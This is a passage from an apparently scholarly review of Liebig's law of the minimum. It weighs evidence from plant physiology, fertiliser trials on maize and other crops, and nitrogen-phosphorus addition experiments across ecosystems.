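Finally, roots cannot take up more of a nutrient than the soil provides. *A Model of Multiple‐Element Limitation for Acclimating Vegetation* (Rastetter and Shaver, 1992) simulates vegetation that continually adjusts its uptake to keep its elements in the best ratio, under two kinds of supply. In the first, the concentration of an element stays fixed however much the plants take. In the second, the plants deplete the element and the environment replaces it at a fixed rate. Once sustained uptake equals that rate, growing more roots does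 not help, and that element alone limits growth. If the soil in the two-organ example released only enough nitrogen for 8 grams of growth a day, doubling the carbon would leave growth at 8 grams even after the plant had adjusted.

Under this kind of single limitation, Rastetter and Shaver found little or no correlation between the model's short-term and long-term responses. Plants may respond to a second input for a while by drawing down a stock in the soil, then stop responding when the stock is gone. Laboratory results obtained at constant concentrations may therefore be a poor guide to what happens in a field.

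These limits make the adjustment theory hard to refute by measuring growth alone, and Gleeson and Tilman write that single-resource responses do not necessarily refute optimal foraging. A better test is to measure the organs. If plants given extra nitrogen kept putting just as much into acquiring it, or put in more, that would count against the theory. The theory would also fail if adding a resource that takes a lot to acquire, and has its own organ, had no effect on growth after the plants had had time to adjust, provided the supply of the other resources could keep up.

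### A test on duckweed

Rubio and colleagues tested the multiple limitation hypothesis against the law of the minimum on *Lemna minor*, a small floating duckweed. They combined nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium and magnesium in pairs, using five doses of each. The plants had time to adjust, since their dry mass increased six- to tenfold in the six days before harvest. Each pair gave ten curves showing how growth changed as one nutrient increased and the other stayed at a fixed dose. Of the 60 curves, 23 fitted the law of the minimum, 17 fitted the multiple limitation hypothesis and 20 fitted neither clearly.

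The results differed between nutrients. Nitrogen followed the multiple limitation hypothesis in 9 of its 15 curves, but never when phosphorus was the other nutrient. Potassium never followed it, and 11 of its 15 curves fitted the law of the minimum. When nitrogen and potassium were paired, extra nitrogen increased growth even at the lowest dose of potassium, but extra potassium had no effect at the lowest dose of nitrogen. Rubio and colleagues suggest that nitrogen behaves differently because it helps regulate how a plant divides its growth between organs, while potassium has no direct link to this process.

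The results for magnesium fitted the multiple limitation hypothesis at all five doses of potassium, probably for a different reason. Plants need large amounts of potassium in their vacuoles, the fluid-filled compartments of their cells, and magnesium can replace some of it there, though potassium can't take over magnesium's more specific functions. The barrel picture excludes this kind of substitution, which requires no change in the plant's allocation.

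The count of 23 probably overstates the support for the law. Rubio and colleagues classed a curve as following the minimum if it went flat too early, and they judged flatness by significance tests on five dishes per treatment, so they could have missed small but real gains. The rises with nitrogen are firmer evidence because each had to pass a significance test. They show that growth can still respond to nitrogen when a second nutrient is scarce, but the many flat curves for potassium show that adjustment does not make every nutrient limiting.

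### Fields made of unequal patches

Several inputs can also limit growth across a field even if no plant adjusts. For example, a field might have two patches of equal size. Patch A has enough nitrogen for 10 units of growth and enough phosphorus for 20, while patch B has enough nitrogen for 20 and enough phosphorus for 10. Growth on each patch equals the lower of the amounts its two nutrients allow. Each dose of fertiliser supplies enough of its nutrient for 5 more units on each patch.

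| Place | Neither | Nitrogen alone | Phosphorus alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Patch B | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Whole field | 20 | 25 | 25 | 30 |

Each patch is limited by a single input, but the field as a whole shows independent co-limitation. A farmer who harvested the patches together might conclude that the crop did not follow Liebig's law.

Berck and Helfand (1990), in *Reconciling the von Liebig and Differentiable Crop Production Functions*, proved a general version of this result. Economists usually fitted smooth curves to the yields of whole fields or farms, while some agronomists found that the minimum rule predicted yields best on uniform plots. Berck and Helfand showed that both could be right. The derivation in their 1988 working paper starts with a field where one input is spread evenly and the other varies from place to place. The extra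 yield from the evenly spread input is then

extra yield per unit = a × (share of the field that this input limits)

where a is the extra growth of a plant limited by that input. If a gram of nitrogen adds 50 grams to a nitrogen-limited plant, and nitrogen limits 60% of the field, each gram adds an average of 30 grams. As the dose rises, more places run short of the other input, so the share falls and the curve flattens. In a field with many kinds of patch it flattens gradually, because each kind reaches its corner at a different dose.

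The shape of the curve depends on how the second input varies. If every amount between two bounds is equally common, the field's yield is quadratic between those bounds. If the amounts follow an exponential distribution, with small amounts common and larger ones steadily rarer, the yield follows Mitscherlich's curve. A good fit of that curve to a field's yields is therefore no evidence that any plant in the field follows it.

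In a second model, the farmer spreads both inputs evenly, but the plants differ in how much growth they get from one input, perhaps because of their genes or an unmeasured nutrient. Berck and Helfand find that the average yield then rises with both inputs, with diminishing gains from each. As evidence that such differences are realistic, they cite a soil study by Nielsen, Biggar and Erh, which found large variations in how easily water moves through the soil, even in land that seemed uniform.

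On an uneven field, a farmer can also substitute one nutrient for another, even though the individual plants can't. The farmer with two patches can harvest 25 units by adding a dose of nitrogen, a dose of phosphorus or half a dose of each. According to *A Strong Test of the von Liebig Hypothesis*, the law implies "square isoquants". An isoquant is a line on a graph of two inputs that joins all the combinations with the same yield. Under the law, the line has a square corner because extra phosphorus can't make up for missing nitrogen. For small doses on the two-patch field, the line is diagonal.

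An experimenter can test whether a mixture of patches explains a response to both nutrients by dividing the field into plots that each contain only one kind of patch. If it does, each plot should respond to only one nutrient at a time, and nitrogen should help most where the soil has least of it relative to phosphorus. If uniform plots still respond to either nutrient added alone, the response needs another explanation. In the duckweed experiment, all the plants in a dish floated on the same 100 millilitres or less of solution, so patches of soil can't explain why nitrogen helped them when potassium was scarce.

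### Species with different needs

In a community of several species, different plants can be short of different nutrients even in perfectly mixed water. Harpole and colleagues note that the law of the minimum described single crop plants before ecologists extended it to whole communities. Danger and colleagues questioned that extension in 2008, and Tilman's 1982 theory of resource competition gives a reason to doubt it.

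Suppose one alga can maintain its numbers as long as the water holds at least 1 unit of nitrogen and 4 of phosphorus, and another needs at least 3 of nitrogen and 2 of phosphorus. If the two coexist stably, their consumption keeps the water at 3 units of nitrogen and 4 of phosphorus. At lower levels one of them would decline, and at higher levels one would grow and use up the surplus. Phosphorus then limits the first alga's growth and nitrogen limits the second's, so adding either nutrient increases the community's growth, at least until the species that benefits begins to crowd out the other.

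Tilman's theory thus links co-limitation to coexistence. Two species that compete only for these nutrients can't coexist stably if the same one limits both, because the species that can survive on less of it will eventually exclude the other. Stable coexistence also requires each species to consume relatively more of the nutrient that limits its own growth. Harpole and colleagues point out that the species need only differ enough in their requirements and their effects on the resources, and don't need completely separate niches.

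Measured nutrient needs differ enough between organisms that the same water can leave some short of nitrogen and others short of phosphorus. Berggren, Sponseller and colleagues (2015), in *Toward an ecologically meaningful view of resource stoichiometry in DOM-dominated aquatic systems*, report that planktonic algae take up roughly 16 atoms of nitrogen for each atom of phosphorus, compared with about 10 for bacteria that feed on organic matter. In water that supplies 13 atoms of nitrogen per atom of phosphorus, the algae would run short of nitrogen and the bacteria would run short of phosphorus. Both figures are rough averages, and the bacterial one varies, but they support the paper's conclusion that both shortages can occur at the same time in one community.

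Growing the species separately would test this explanation. In the same water, each species should respond to only one of the two nutrients at a time. In the mixed community, the species that increase after nitrogen is added should differ from those that increase after phosphorus is added. If every species responded to either nutrient added alone, differences between species could not account for the community's response.

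### Limits that alternate within a season

A mixture can also occur over time. From 2007 to 2010, Farrior and colleagues applied three levels of nitrogen and two of water to 36 plots of Minnesota grassland sown with 32 species, then weighed the leaves and fine roots. Nitrogen increased leaf mass, while water had no significant effect on it. Water increased fine-root mass by 272 grams per square metre on plots without added nitrogen, but had no significant effect at the highest level of nitrogen.

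These results contradict both simple theories. Under the law of the minimum, plants should have responded to only one of the two resources. Under the multiple limitation hypothesis, watered plants should have put less into gathering water, but they grew more roots.

Farrior and colleagues explain the results with a model in which a single resource limits photosynthesis at any one moment. In dry spells, that resource is water. After rain, plants have enough water and light limits them instead. They could capture more light with more leaves, but nitrogen limits how many leaves they can build. Watering lengthens the wet periods, so roots become more valuable for gathering nitrogen, unless the experimenter has already supplied plenty of it. Over the whole season, growth depends on both water and nitrogen.

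The model also includes competition, which the two-organ example left out. Roots take water and nitrogen from neighbours as well as from unused soil. A plant can therefore gain by growing more roots than would be best if it grew alone, but this makes the whole stand less productive. Natural selection may favour this split even though it doesn't maximise growth.

The model accounts for nearly all the significant responses, though not for a fall in the mass of flowers and seeds on watered plots. But Farrior and colleagues built it after seeing the results, so the match shows only that alternating limits could have produced them. Measurements over hours would be a stricter test. If the model is right, water should increase photosynthesis in a dry spell and have no effect just after rain. A plant that responded to both water and light in the same hour would be evidence against the model.

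### A rule for the parts and a rule for the whole

The minimum rule can hold for each patch, species or moment and still fail for the whole field, community or season. The two-patch field has enough nitrogen in total for 30 units of growth, and enough phosphorus for 30. Applied to these totals, the rule predicts a harvest of 30, but the field yields 20 because patch B cannot use the spare phosphorus on patch A. The rule also predicts that adding either fertiliser alone will not help, but each adds 5 units.

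Calculating growth from totals can overestimate it but can't underestimate it, because the minimum of the totals is never less than the sum of the separate minimums. Berck and Helfand prove a related result: if an input becomes more unevenly spread while its average stays the same, the yield falls or stays the same. Ignoring adjustment can instead lead to an underestimate. A forecast that held the two-organ plant's split fixed would predict 8 grams of growth after the soil was enriched, but the plant would eventually reach 12.

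Which rule is more useful depends on how finely someone can measure conditions and act on them. Berck and Helfand describe a study by Perrin that compared fertiliser recommendations from the minimum rule with those from a smooth quadratic formula. The minimum rule gave slightly higher profits when Perrin used detailed information about each soil, but the quadratic formula gave much higher profits when he used only average soil characteristics.

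## What fertiliser trials on crops found

Fertiliser trials come closest to the question that Sprengel and Liebig asked. The experimenter grows one variety of one crop on small plots of similar soil, measures the doses and weighs the harvest. The strict minimum rule should be most likely to hold under these conditions. Agricultural economists have still argued about such trials for decades, at times about the same plots of maize, because how much fertiliser they advise farmers to buy depends on whether they model the yield response as a plateau or a smooth curve.

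### The Iowa maize trial

The most disputed yields come from a 1952 trial in western Iowa, described in *Crop Response Surfaces and Economic Optima in Fertilizer Use* (Heady, Pesek and Brown, 1955). The researchers grew maize on a lime-rich silt loam with nine doses each of nitrogen and phosphate, from 0 to 320 pounds per acre in steps of 40. They tested 57 of the 81 possible combinations on two plots each, and assigned the treatments to the 114 plots at random.

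So many doses allow a sharper comparison than four cells do. Suppose the experimenter holds phosphate at a low dose and raises nitrogen step by step. Under the minimum rule, the yield climbs until phosphate runs short, then stays flat as nitrogen increases further, apart from chance differences. With more phosphate, the yield should climb along the same line and go flat at a higher dose of nitrogen. Under Baule's product, the two lines separate from the start, because phosphate raises the yield at every dose of nitrogen.

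Nitrogen and phosphate were both scarce in the Iowa soil. Plots given 120 pounds of nitrogen and no phosphate averaged 24.8 bushels per acre (a bushel of maize weighs 56 pounds, or about 25 kilograms). Plots given 40 pounds of phosphate and no nitrogen averaged 28.6 bushels. Plots given both, at 160 pounds of nitrogen and 40 of phosphate, averaged 101.5 bushels.

Heady and colleagues compared that last figure with the 102.5 bushels they got from 80 pounds of nitrogen and 240 of phosphate. Two very different mixtures gave almost the same harvest, so a farmer could treat the nutrients as substitutes even if they did not replace each other in the plant's chemistry. The researchers described the law of the minimum as one extreme among several possible yield surfaces. They thought its pure form was probably less common than the others and did not fit it to their yields.

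But the two harvests are compatible with the law. Under the minimum rule, the first harvest shows that 40 pounds of phosphate can support at least 101.5 bushels, and the second that 80 pounds of nitrogen can support at least 102.5. A plot given 80 pounds of nitrogen and 40 of phosphate, the smaller dose of each, should therefore yield about 101 bushels. The smooth formula that Heady and colleagues preferred predicts only 82 for that plot. Evidence of substitution has to come from a comparison like this, where cutting one nutrient lowers the yield unless more of the other makes up for it.

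Their preferred formula was

yield = −5.682 − 0.316N − 0.417P + 6.3512√N + 8.5155√P + 0.3410√(NP)

where N and P are the pounds of nitrogen and phosphate per acre. It accounted for 91% of the variation in yield, compared with 83% for a quadratic. They rejected Mitscherlich's curve because it can't turn downwards, and their yields did fall when they kept increasing one nutrient alone. The square-root formula has its own faults, though. It predicts a harvest of minus 5.7 bushels without fertiliser, and it gives 88.5 bushels for the treatment that actually averaged 101.5. It also puts the highest yield at 398 pounds of nitrogen and 337 of phosphate, both above the largest doses in the trial.

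### Plateaus against polynomials

By the 1980s, most economists who worked on fertiliser used polynomials, such as the quadratic and, loosely, its square-root variant. Ackello-Ogutu, Paris and Williams (1985), in *Testing a von Liebig Crop Response Function against Polynomial Specifications*, objected that these formulas assume that nutrients can substitute for one another and recommend too much fertiliser. They compared a minimum function with a quadratic and a square-root formula, using maize yields from a trial of phosphorus and potassium. According to Chambers and Lichtenberg (1994), in *A Nonparametric Approach to the von Liebig-Paris Technology*, the tests tended to count against the polynomials but not against the minimum function.

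An ordinary significance test can't make these comparisons, because it compares a formula with a simpler version of itself, such as a quadratic with a straight line. Neither a quadratic nor a minimum with a plateau is a simpler version of the other. Economists therefore used a "nonnested" test, which the statistician David Cox devised and Pesaran extended. The researcher assumes that one formula is true, calculates how well the rival should then fit, and rejects the first formula if the rival's actual fit is too far from that figure. The researcher then swaps the formulas and repeats the test, so it can reject both formulas or neither.

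Grimm, Paris and Williams (1987), in *A von Liebig Model for Water and Nitrogen Crop Response*, applied this method to five crops, each from a different trial in the western United States between 1969 and 1972. The inputs were irrigation water and nitrogen. Hexem and Heady had already published a preferred polynomial for each trial, and Grimm and colleagues compared it to a straight-line minimum with a plateau. In the table, a test score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is evidence against the formula at the 5% level.

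| Crop and site | Plots | Polynomial | Variation explained by minimum | Variation explained by polynomial | Test score of minimum | Test score of polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, Colby, Kansas | 44 | Quadratic | 95% | 94% | −1.36 | −3.91 |
| Maize for silage, Mesa, Arizona | 44 | Three-halves power | 71% | 76% | −1.87 | 0.55 |
| Winter wheat, Yuma Valley, Arizona | 66 | Quadratic | 76% | 76% | −0.96 | −3.85 |
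| Cotton, Fresno County, California | 26 | Square root | 96% | 93% | 0.61 | −3.01 |
| Sugar beet, Mesa, Arizona | 44 | Quadratic | 62% | 62% | 0.23 | −1.60 |

The tests did not reject the minimum in any of the five trials, but they rejected the polynomial for maize, wheat and cotton. Grimm and colleagues could see a plateau in the raw maize and cotton yields, but not clearly in the others. They also note that the trials used doses suited to fitting polynomials, so the design did not favour the minimum.

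The law survived the silage test only because the scores in the table include a correction. The original test rejects true formulas too often when there are few plots. Without the correction, the minimum scored −3.33 for silage and failed, while the polynomial passed. Silage is made from the whole plant, and Grimm and colleagues wondered whether the plateau fits only crops whose harvest is part of the plant. *A Strong Test of the von Liebig Hypothesis* covers only maize and wheat, because agronomists expect the law to hold for crops with determinate flowering, which flower over a limited period.

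### One field, two recommendations

In the Kansas maize trial, the minimum and quadratic formulas explained almost the same share of the variation but lead to very different doses of nitrogen, so how well a formula fits is a poor guide to the advice that follows from it. The next table gives the yields each formula predicts with 22.5 acre-inches of water (an acre-inch covers an acre one inch deep), which is more than enough under the minimum rule.

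| Nitrogen (pounds per acre) | Yield under the minimum (pounds per acre) | Yield under the quadratic (pounds per acre) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,950 | 2,850 |
| 70 | 5,500 | 5,830 |
| 140 | 9,050 | 7,990 |
| 210 | 9,050 | 9,340 |
| 254 | 9,050 | 9,770 |

Grimm and colleagues priced maize at 5.4 cents a pound and nitrogen at 33 cents. Under the law of the minimum, each pound of nitrogen adds 50.7 pounds of maize, worth $2.74, until the dose reaches 140 pounds. More nitrogen adds nothing, so the farmer should stop at 140 pounds. A moderate change in prices would not alter this advice, because the return on each extra pound drops from $2.74 to zero at that dose.

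Under the quadratic, the extra yield from a pound of nitrogen is

48.4 − 0.167N

pounds of maize. At 140 pounds this is still about 25 pounds of maize, worth $1.35, so the farmer should continue. The return falls to the 33-cent cost of the nitrogen at 254 pounds, which is the most profitable dose. The same yields thus support a recommendation of either 140 pounds or 254.

If the minimum formula is right, a farmer who applies 254 pounds wastes $38 per acre. If the quadratic is right, a farmer who stops at 140 saves that $38 but gives up $96 worth of maize, a net loss of $58. At these prices, a farmer who considers the two formulas equally likely would do better with the larger dose. This calculation leaves out the damage from surplus nitrogen reaching rivers and groundwater. The common complaint that polynomials recommend too much fertiliser assumes the plateau is real.

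The gap was much smaller for some of the other crops. The most profitable dose for wheat was 140 pounds with the law of the minimum and 143 with the quadratic, and for cotton it was 105 and 118. For sugar beet the doses were about 200 and 275, but Grimm and colleagues could not precisely locate the dose at which sugar beet yield levels off. Their estimate of it had a standard error of 48 pounds, compared with 12 for maize.

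Advisers have mostly avoided the sharp corner where a straight line meets a plateau. Bäckman et al. report in *Fertilizer trials* that extension services, which advise farmers, often use the quadratic and seldom use the straight line with a plateau. Cerrato and Blackmer, cited by Chambers and Lichtenberg, compared five formulas and found that a quadratic curve ending in a plateau best described maize's response to nitrogen. In this formula, the gains shrink gradually until yield levels off. Nafziger and Sawyer (2008) fitted it most often when they built regional nitrogen guidelines for maize from many trials, as they describe in *Economic Optimization Using Input Response Data*.

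An older rule of thumb depends more directly on Liebig's law. For almost fifty years, advisers told American farmers to apply 1.2 pounds of nitrogen for every bushel of maize they expected to harvest. This advice assumes, as Liebig's law does, that each bushel requires a fixed amount of nitrogen, and its figure is close to the 1.1 pounds per bushel that the Kansas minimum implies below its plateau. *Empirical Investigation of Stanford's 1.2 Rule* shows that the advice makes economic sense only if yields follow the minimum rule and the corner, where more nitrogen stops raising yield, falls at 1.2 pounds per bushel in all growing conditions. Its tests gave little support to that combination. A crop could still follow the minimum rule on each field if the corners lay elsewhere.

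### Why the same Iowa yields gave different verdicts

Frank, Beattie and Embleton (1990), in *A comparison of alternative crop response models*, refitted the Iowa maize yields with three formulas: a quadratic, a straight-line minimum, and Baule's product of two Mitscherlich curves. Nonnested tests favoured the product. They concluded that maize yields reach a plateau, but that nitrogen and phosphorus can partly substitute for each other below it. If that is true, the strict law of the minimum is false for this field.

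Two years later, Paris (1992), in *The von Liebig Hypothesis*, came to the opposite conclusion from the same trial. His own hybrid of the minimum rule and Mitscherlich's curve did better than a square-root formula and the three formulas that Frank and colleagues had used.

The choice of formulas explains much of the disagreement. The product differs from a straight-line minimum in two ways, because it curves and it allows substitution. Frank and colleagues' rejection of the straight-line minimum could therefore have been due to its straightness alone. Paris's hybrid curves but doesn't allow substitution, so comparing it with the product tests substitution separately. Paris agreed with Frank and colleagues that the straight-line version was wrong, and according to Chambers and Lichtenberg, he rejected it and both polynomials at the 1% level.

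His case against the product was weaker, because he could reject it only at the 5% level. If the product were correct, chance would produce a result that extreme in up to 5% of such trials. The Iowa yields are therefore good evidence that the response to each nutrient curves, but much weaker evidence that extra phosphorus does nothing while nitrogen is scarcer. Paris also argued for the law in *The Return of von Liebig's “Law of the Minimum”*, written for agronomists. There, the minimum outperformed both a square-root formula and the product for maize with nitrogen and phosphorus and for cotton with nitrogen and water.

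The verdict also depends on where a formula places the random error. The simplest method adds it to the finished yield:

yield = min(nitrogen-limited yield, phosphorus-limited yield, plateau) + error

An error term outside the brackets represents chance events that occur after the limiting nutrient has set the harvest, such as a mistake in weighing. Berck and Helfand instead put a separate error inside the brackets for each term. The supplies of nitrogen and phosphorus then vary among plots that received the same doses, so different nutrients can limit different plots.

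As in the field with two patches, the average yield of such plots can respond to either nutrient even though only one nutrient limits each plot. A researcher who fitted the formula with a single error term added at the end might conclude that the nutrients were substitutes.

Paris extended his tests to "switching regressions", which treat the plots limited by each nutrient as separate groups, and reports that these strengthened the case for the law of the minimum. But Berck and Helfand's argument about uneven land also applies within a single plot, so the whole plot's yield could still follow a smooth curve even if each plant obeys the law.

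Researchers have continued to use the Iowa yields to develop statistical methods. Ramsey (2019) applied a Bayesian model to them, partly because the earlier tests rely on approximations that are accurate only in large samples. Moeltner, Ramsey and Neill (2021), in *Bayesian Kinked Regression with Unobserved Thresholds*, compare two approaches. One estimates the probability that each input limited a given plot, and the other estimates the dose at which the limit changes from one input to the other.

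### A test without a formula

In *A Strong Test of the von Liebig Hypothesis*, Peter Berck, Jacqueline Geoghegan and Stephen Stohs tested the one claim that all versions of the law share, that an input has no effect on yield while another input is limiting. This let them avoid choosing between straight lines and curves. The paper appeared in a journal in 2000, and a 1998 working paper gives the method and results in full.

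Berck, Geoghegan and Stohs used 12 trials of maize and wheat from the same western collection that Grimm and colleagues had used. Most trials had 44 plots and covered 13 of the 25 combinations of five water levels and five nitrogen levels. For each trial, they started with the average yield of each treatment. The differences between plots with the same treatment showed how much variation to expect from chance.

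They then sorted the treatments into those limited by water and those limited by nitrogen. Under the law, two nitrogen-limited treatments that received the same amount of nitrogen must have equal yields, however much water each received. Nobody knows in advance where the boundary between the groups lies, so the researchers listed all 82 possible arrangements. The law could pass if any one of them matched the yields.

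The researchers first tested whether yields that should be equal under each arrangement differed on average as water or nitrogen increased. In each of the 12 trials, at least some arrangements passed. The second test measured how much worse the fit became when those yields were forced to be equal. In 8 of the 12 trials, every arrangement failed this test, even with the most lenient cut-off the method allowed, 21.03. Most of the failures were clear, with scores of 28 to 86, but one trial exceeded the cut-off by less than half a point.

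In the eight trials, yields that should have been equal under Liebig's law differed by more than chance would explain, but the rises and falls roughly cancelled out, whereas Baule's product predicts only rises. The test of averages used just 10 to 20 pairs of treatments, so it could have missed a small steady gain, but such a gain wouldn't explain the large differences. Harm from too much water or nitrogen is one possible explanation, because the researchers' version of the law doesn't allow yields to fall.

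This is consistent with the success of the law of the minimum in 1987. Grimm and colleagues asked whether the law described the yields better than a polynomial did, while Berck, Geoghegan and Stohs asked whether it described them within experimental error. A formula can easily beat a polynomial and still miss the yields by more than experimental error. A forecaster who must choose one formula may find the first question more useful, but only the second tests whether the law is true of a plot.

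Chambers and Lichtenberg also avoided fixed formulas. Their data came from a three-year trial in Maryland of maize grown after winter wheat, one of three legumes or bare fallow. They drew frontiers around the observed yields and found a nitrogen plateau whenever temperature, rainfall and the growth of the winter crop were held below the highest values in the sample. The nitrogen needed for each extra bushel also tended to increase as yields rose towards the plateau, which again favours a curve over a straight line. But their method never goes beyond the observed yields, so a response that was still rising slowly at the highest dose could look like a plateau. The trial also varied only one nutrient, so they could not test for substitution between nutrients.

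### Plateaus that vary with the season

A farmer chooses the nitrogen dose before knowing the weather. The crop might be able to use 180 pounds in a good year but only 100 in a dry one. In *Crop Input Response Functions with Stochastic Plateaus*, Tembo, Brorsen and colleagues (2008) developed a method that lets the plateau vary randomly between fields and years, and used it to find the best nitrogen dose for wheat.

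With a straight-line response, the rule for the best dose is simple. An extra pound of nitrogen pays only in years when nitrogen turns out to be the limit, so the farmer should add nitrogen until

chance that nitrogen is limiting = r/(pb)

where r is the price of a pound of nitrogen, p is the price of a pound of the crop, and b is the extra crop per pound of nitrogen while nitrogen is limiting. For the Kansas maize, this is 0.33/(0.054 × 50.7), or about 12%. The farmer should stop when there is only a 12% chance that more nitrogen would help. If the plateau followed a bell curve around 9,047 pounds, with a standard deviation of 1,000, the best dose would be about 163 pounds instead of 140.

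Nitrogen is cheap in this example, so the farmer buys some that will go unused in most years. If its price rose enough to push the ratio above one half, the best dose would fall below 140. Tembo, Brorsen and Epplin (2003), in *Linear Response Stochastic Plateau Functions*, likewise find that the random plateau raises or lowers the recommended dose depending on whether the price ratio is above or below a threshold. *Estimating economically optimal levels of nitrogen fertilizer in no-tillage continuous corn* applies such models to maize grown without ploughing, and suggests that using less nitrogen could raise expected profit and reduce environmental harm.

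In models of this kind, the law holds within each season, but the average yield over many years rises smoothly with nitrogen and also increases with anything that raises the plateau, such as irrigation.

### Nutrients that stretch

The QUEFTS model, which Dutch agronomists introduced in 1990 to predict maize yields on tropical soils, drops a different assumption of Liebig's barrel, that a kilogram of crop always needs the same amount of nitrogen. In QUEFTS, a kilogram of nitrogen in the plant can support from about 30 kilograms of grain, when nitrogen is plentiful, to about 70, when it is scarce and the plant has diluted it as far as it can. The range is about 200 to 600 kilograms of grain for a kilogram of phosphorus, and about 30 to 120 for a kilogram of potassium.

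QUEFTS first estimates how much of each nutrient the soil and fertiliser can supply. It then estimates the crop's uptake of each nutrient twice, once based on the supply of each of the other two, and keeps the lower estimate. This step applies the minimum rule, but the model does not apply the rule to the crop as a whole. Each uptake gives a range of possible yields. The model combines the ranges two nutrients at a time and averages the results, so the final harvest depends on all three. Extra phosphorus can therefore raise the yield a little even when nitrogen is scarcer, because the crop produces more from each kilogram of nitrogen.

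### What a trial of one crop leaves out

Each of these trials measured a single sown crop. The plants were of the same variety and had similar needs, so if nitrogen helped some at the expense of others, the harvest would hardly show it. In a meadow or a lake, one species can replace another when nutrients are added, and the new species may be short of something else. A maize trial can't show how often that happens or how much it changes total growth.

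The trials also cover only particular places and seasons. Heady and colleagues warn that their results apply directly only to soil of the same type and fertility. The spring of 1952 was cool and wet, with ample rain until mid-August, which suited heavy fertilising. They also sowed 18,000 maize plants per acre on every plot and suspected that this density had limited the response to the largest doses. A plateau in such a trial may therefore come from having too few plants, and denser planting might raise it.

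The limiting input can also change over time. In the Maryland trial, maize that followed legumes gave high yields without nitrogen fertiliser, while maize that followed wheat or bare fallow needed more of it to reach the same yield. Legumes leave some of the nitrogen from their root bacteria in the soil for the next crop. A one-year trial after wheat would correctly identify nitrogen as a limiting factor. Over a rotation of several years that included legumes, the harvest might instead depend on whatever limited the legumes, such as phosphorus. An experimenter could not discover this by measuring only the maize in a single season.

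## What nutrient-addition experiments across ecosystems found

Ecologists who fertilise a meadow, a stream bed or a bottle of lake water usually measure everything that grows there instead of a single crop. They have run more than a thousand such experiments with nitrogen and phosphorus, using many different doses and methods. Meta-analyses convert the results to a common scale and pool them to estimate how often whole communities respond to one nutrient, both or neither.

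### Average responses on land, in lakes and in the sea

Elser, Bracken and colleagues (2007), in *Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers*, collected 653 experiments from fresh water, 243 from the sea and 173 from land. They included only experiments that had tested nitrogen and phosphorus separately. Researchers may test only the nutrient they expect to be limiting, and including such trials would have biased the result toward those expectations.

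They measured each effect with the log response ratio:

response ratio = ln(E/C)

E is the biomass or production of the fertilised community, C is that of the untreated control, and ln is the natural logarithm. A ratio of 0 means no effect, 0.5 means the fertilised community grew about 1.6 times as much as the control, and 1.0 means 2.7 times as much. The units cancel, so results measured in grams of grass per square metre can be averaged with results measured in micrograms of chlorophyll per litre.

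On average, adding either nitrogen or phosphorus increased growth on land, in fresh water and in the sea. The two nutrients' effects were statistically indistinguishable on land and in fresh water, although many ecologists had thought that nitrogen limited growth on land and phosphorus limited it in lakes. Nitrogen had the larger effect in the sea, as they had expected, but most of the marine experiments took place in shallow coastal water, where phosphorus-rich pollution may have exaggerated the need for nitrogen. Adding both nutrients increased growth more than adding just one in all three environments, and most of all in fresh water.

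Responses differed more among habitats within each environment. Forests responded more to phosphorus than to nitrogen, but most of the forest experiments were in the tropics, where minerals in old soils bind much of the phosphorus. Tundra responded more to nitrogen, though this average comes from only seven or eight experiments. Algae on lake beds responded more to phosphorus, and adding nitrogen as well had little further effect. Algae floating in open water responded equally to the two nutrients.

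The experiments also differed greatly in length. They averaged about 7 days for plankton, 40 for lake and stream beds, and 120 for the seabed. On land, they averaged about 450 days in wetlands, 960 in forests and shrubland, 1,900 in grassland and 2,200 in tundra. Elser and colleagues found mostly weak links between an experiment's length and the size of the response within each habitat, and they argue that researchers match the length to how fast the organisms reproduce. But the match is imperfect, because a week is long enough for planktonic algae to go through several generations and for one species to overtake another, while 960 days is a small part of a tree's life. Equal response ratios can therefore reflect a change of species in one place and faster growth of the same individuals in another.

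Elser and colleagues think adding both nutrients produced such large gains because adding one quickly causes a shortage of the other, which would mean that nature supplies the two in nearly balanced amounts. This explanation relies on the law of the minimum, and the 10-and-12 plant behaves this way. Their significance test also compares adding both nutrients only with adding one, so a combined gain that was just the sum of the two separate gains would pass too.

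An average can show a response to both nutrients even when no site responds to both. Suppose nitrogen doubles growth in half of all lakes and has no effect in the others, while phosphorus does the reverse. Every lake then follows Liebig's law. But the average response ratio is 0.35 for each nutrient, a gain of 41%, and 0.69 for the pair, a gain of 100%. Judging by these averages, lakes respond to either nutrient and gain more from the pair than the sum of the separate gains, but neither is true of any lake.

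### 641 experiments, one at a time

Harpole and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying each experiment separately. They used the 641 experiments in the same collection that had a full factorial design, and applied their threshold of 38.5% above the control. The last column of the table shows what the strict minimum rule allows for a uniform plant with fixed supplies.

| Response | Experiments | Share | Possible under the minimum rule? |
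|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 114 | 18% | Yes, if the nutrients are equally or almost equally scarce |
| Independent co-limitation | 65 | 10% | No |
| Serial limitation | 141 | 22% | Yes |
| Single limitation | 95 | 15% | Yes |
| Negative response | 95 | 15% | No |
| No response | 131 | 20% | Yes, if something else limits growth |

About 65% of the experiments showed limitation by nitrogen or phosphorus. Strict co-limitation appeared in 28% of experiments, and serial or single limitation, which fit Liebig's law most easily, appeared in 37%. The proportions of each type were similar in fresh water, in the sea and on land. In the 65 cases of independent co-limitation, the gain from adding both nutrients was larger than the sum of the separate gains 36 times, roughly equal to it 7 times and smaller 22 times.

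Synergy occurred in 54% of the experiments, making it more common than co-limitation. All the simultaneous and serial cases of co-limitation, together with the 36 independent ones, make up only 45%. The remaining synergistic cases probably come from experiments with negative responses. In 59 of those, one nutrient alone reduced growth, and adding both reversed the loss.

That reversal makes poisoning an unlikely cause, since a toxic dose of nitrogen should still be toxic when phosphorus is added too. Growth fell under the combined treatment in only 14 experiments. Harpole and colleagues suggest instead that a surplus of one nutrient worsened the imbalance inside the plants, which they connect with Liebscher's law of the optimum. Fertiliser can also make plants more attractive to herbivores, acidify the soil or lead plants to use up the soil's water. In the remaining 22 negative cases, growth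 never fell below the control. Harpole and colleagues classed these as negative because adding both nutrients increased growth by less than the sum of the separate increases.

They conclude that these results would contradict the law in at least one in four experiments. This figure counts simultaneous co-limitation against the law, but their threshold would also classify the 10-and-12 plant as simultaneously co-limited, even though its growth follows the law exactly. Without the simultaneous cases, independent co-limitation contradicts the law in 10% of the experiments. Negative responses also contradict it and bring the share back to 25%, but some of those may be due to chance.

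### What the threshold does to the shares

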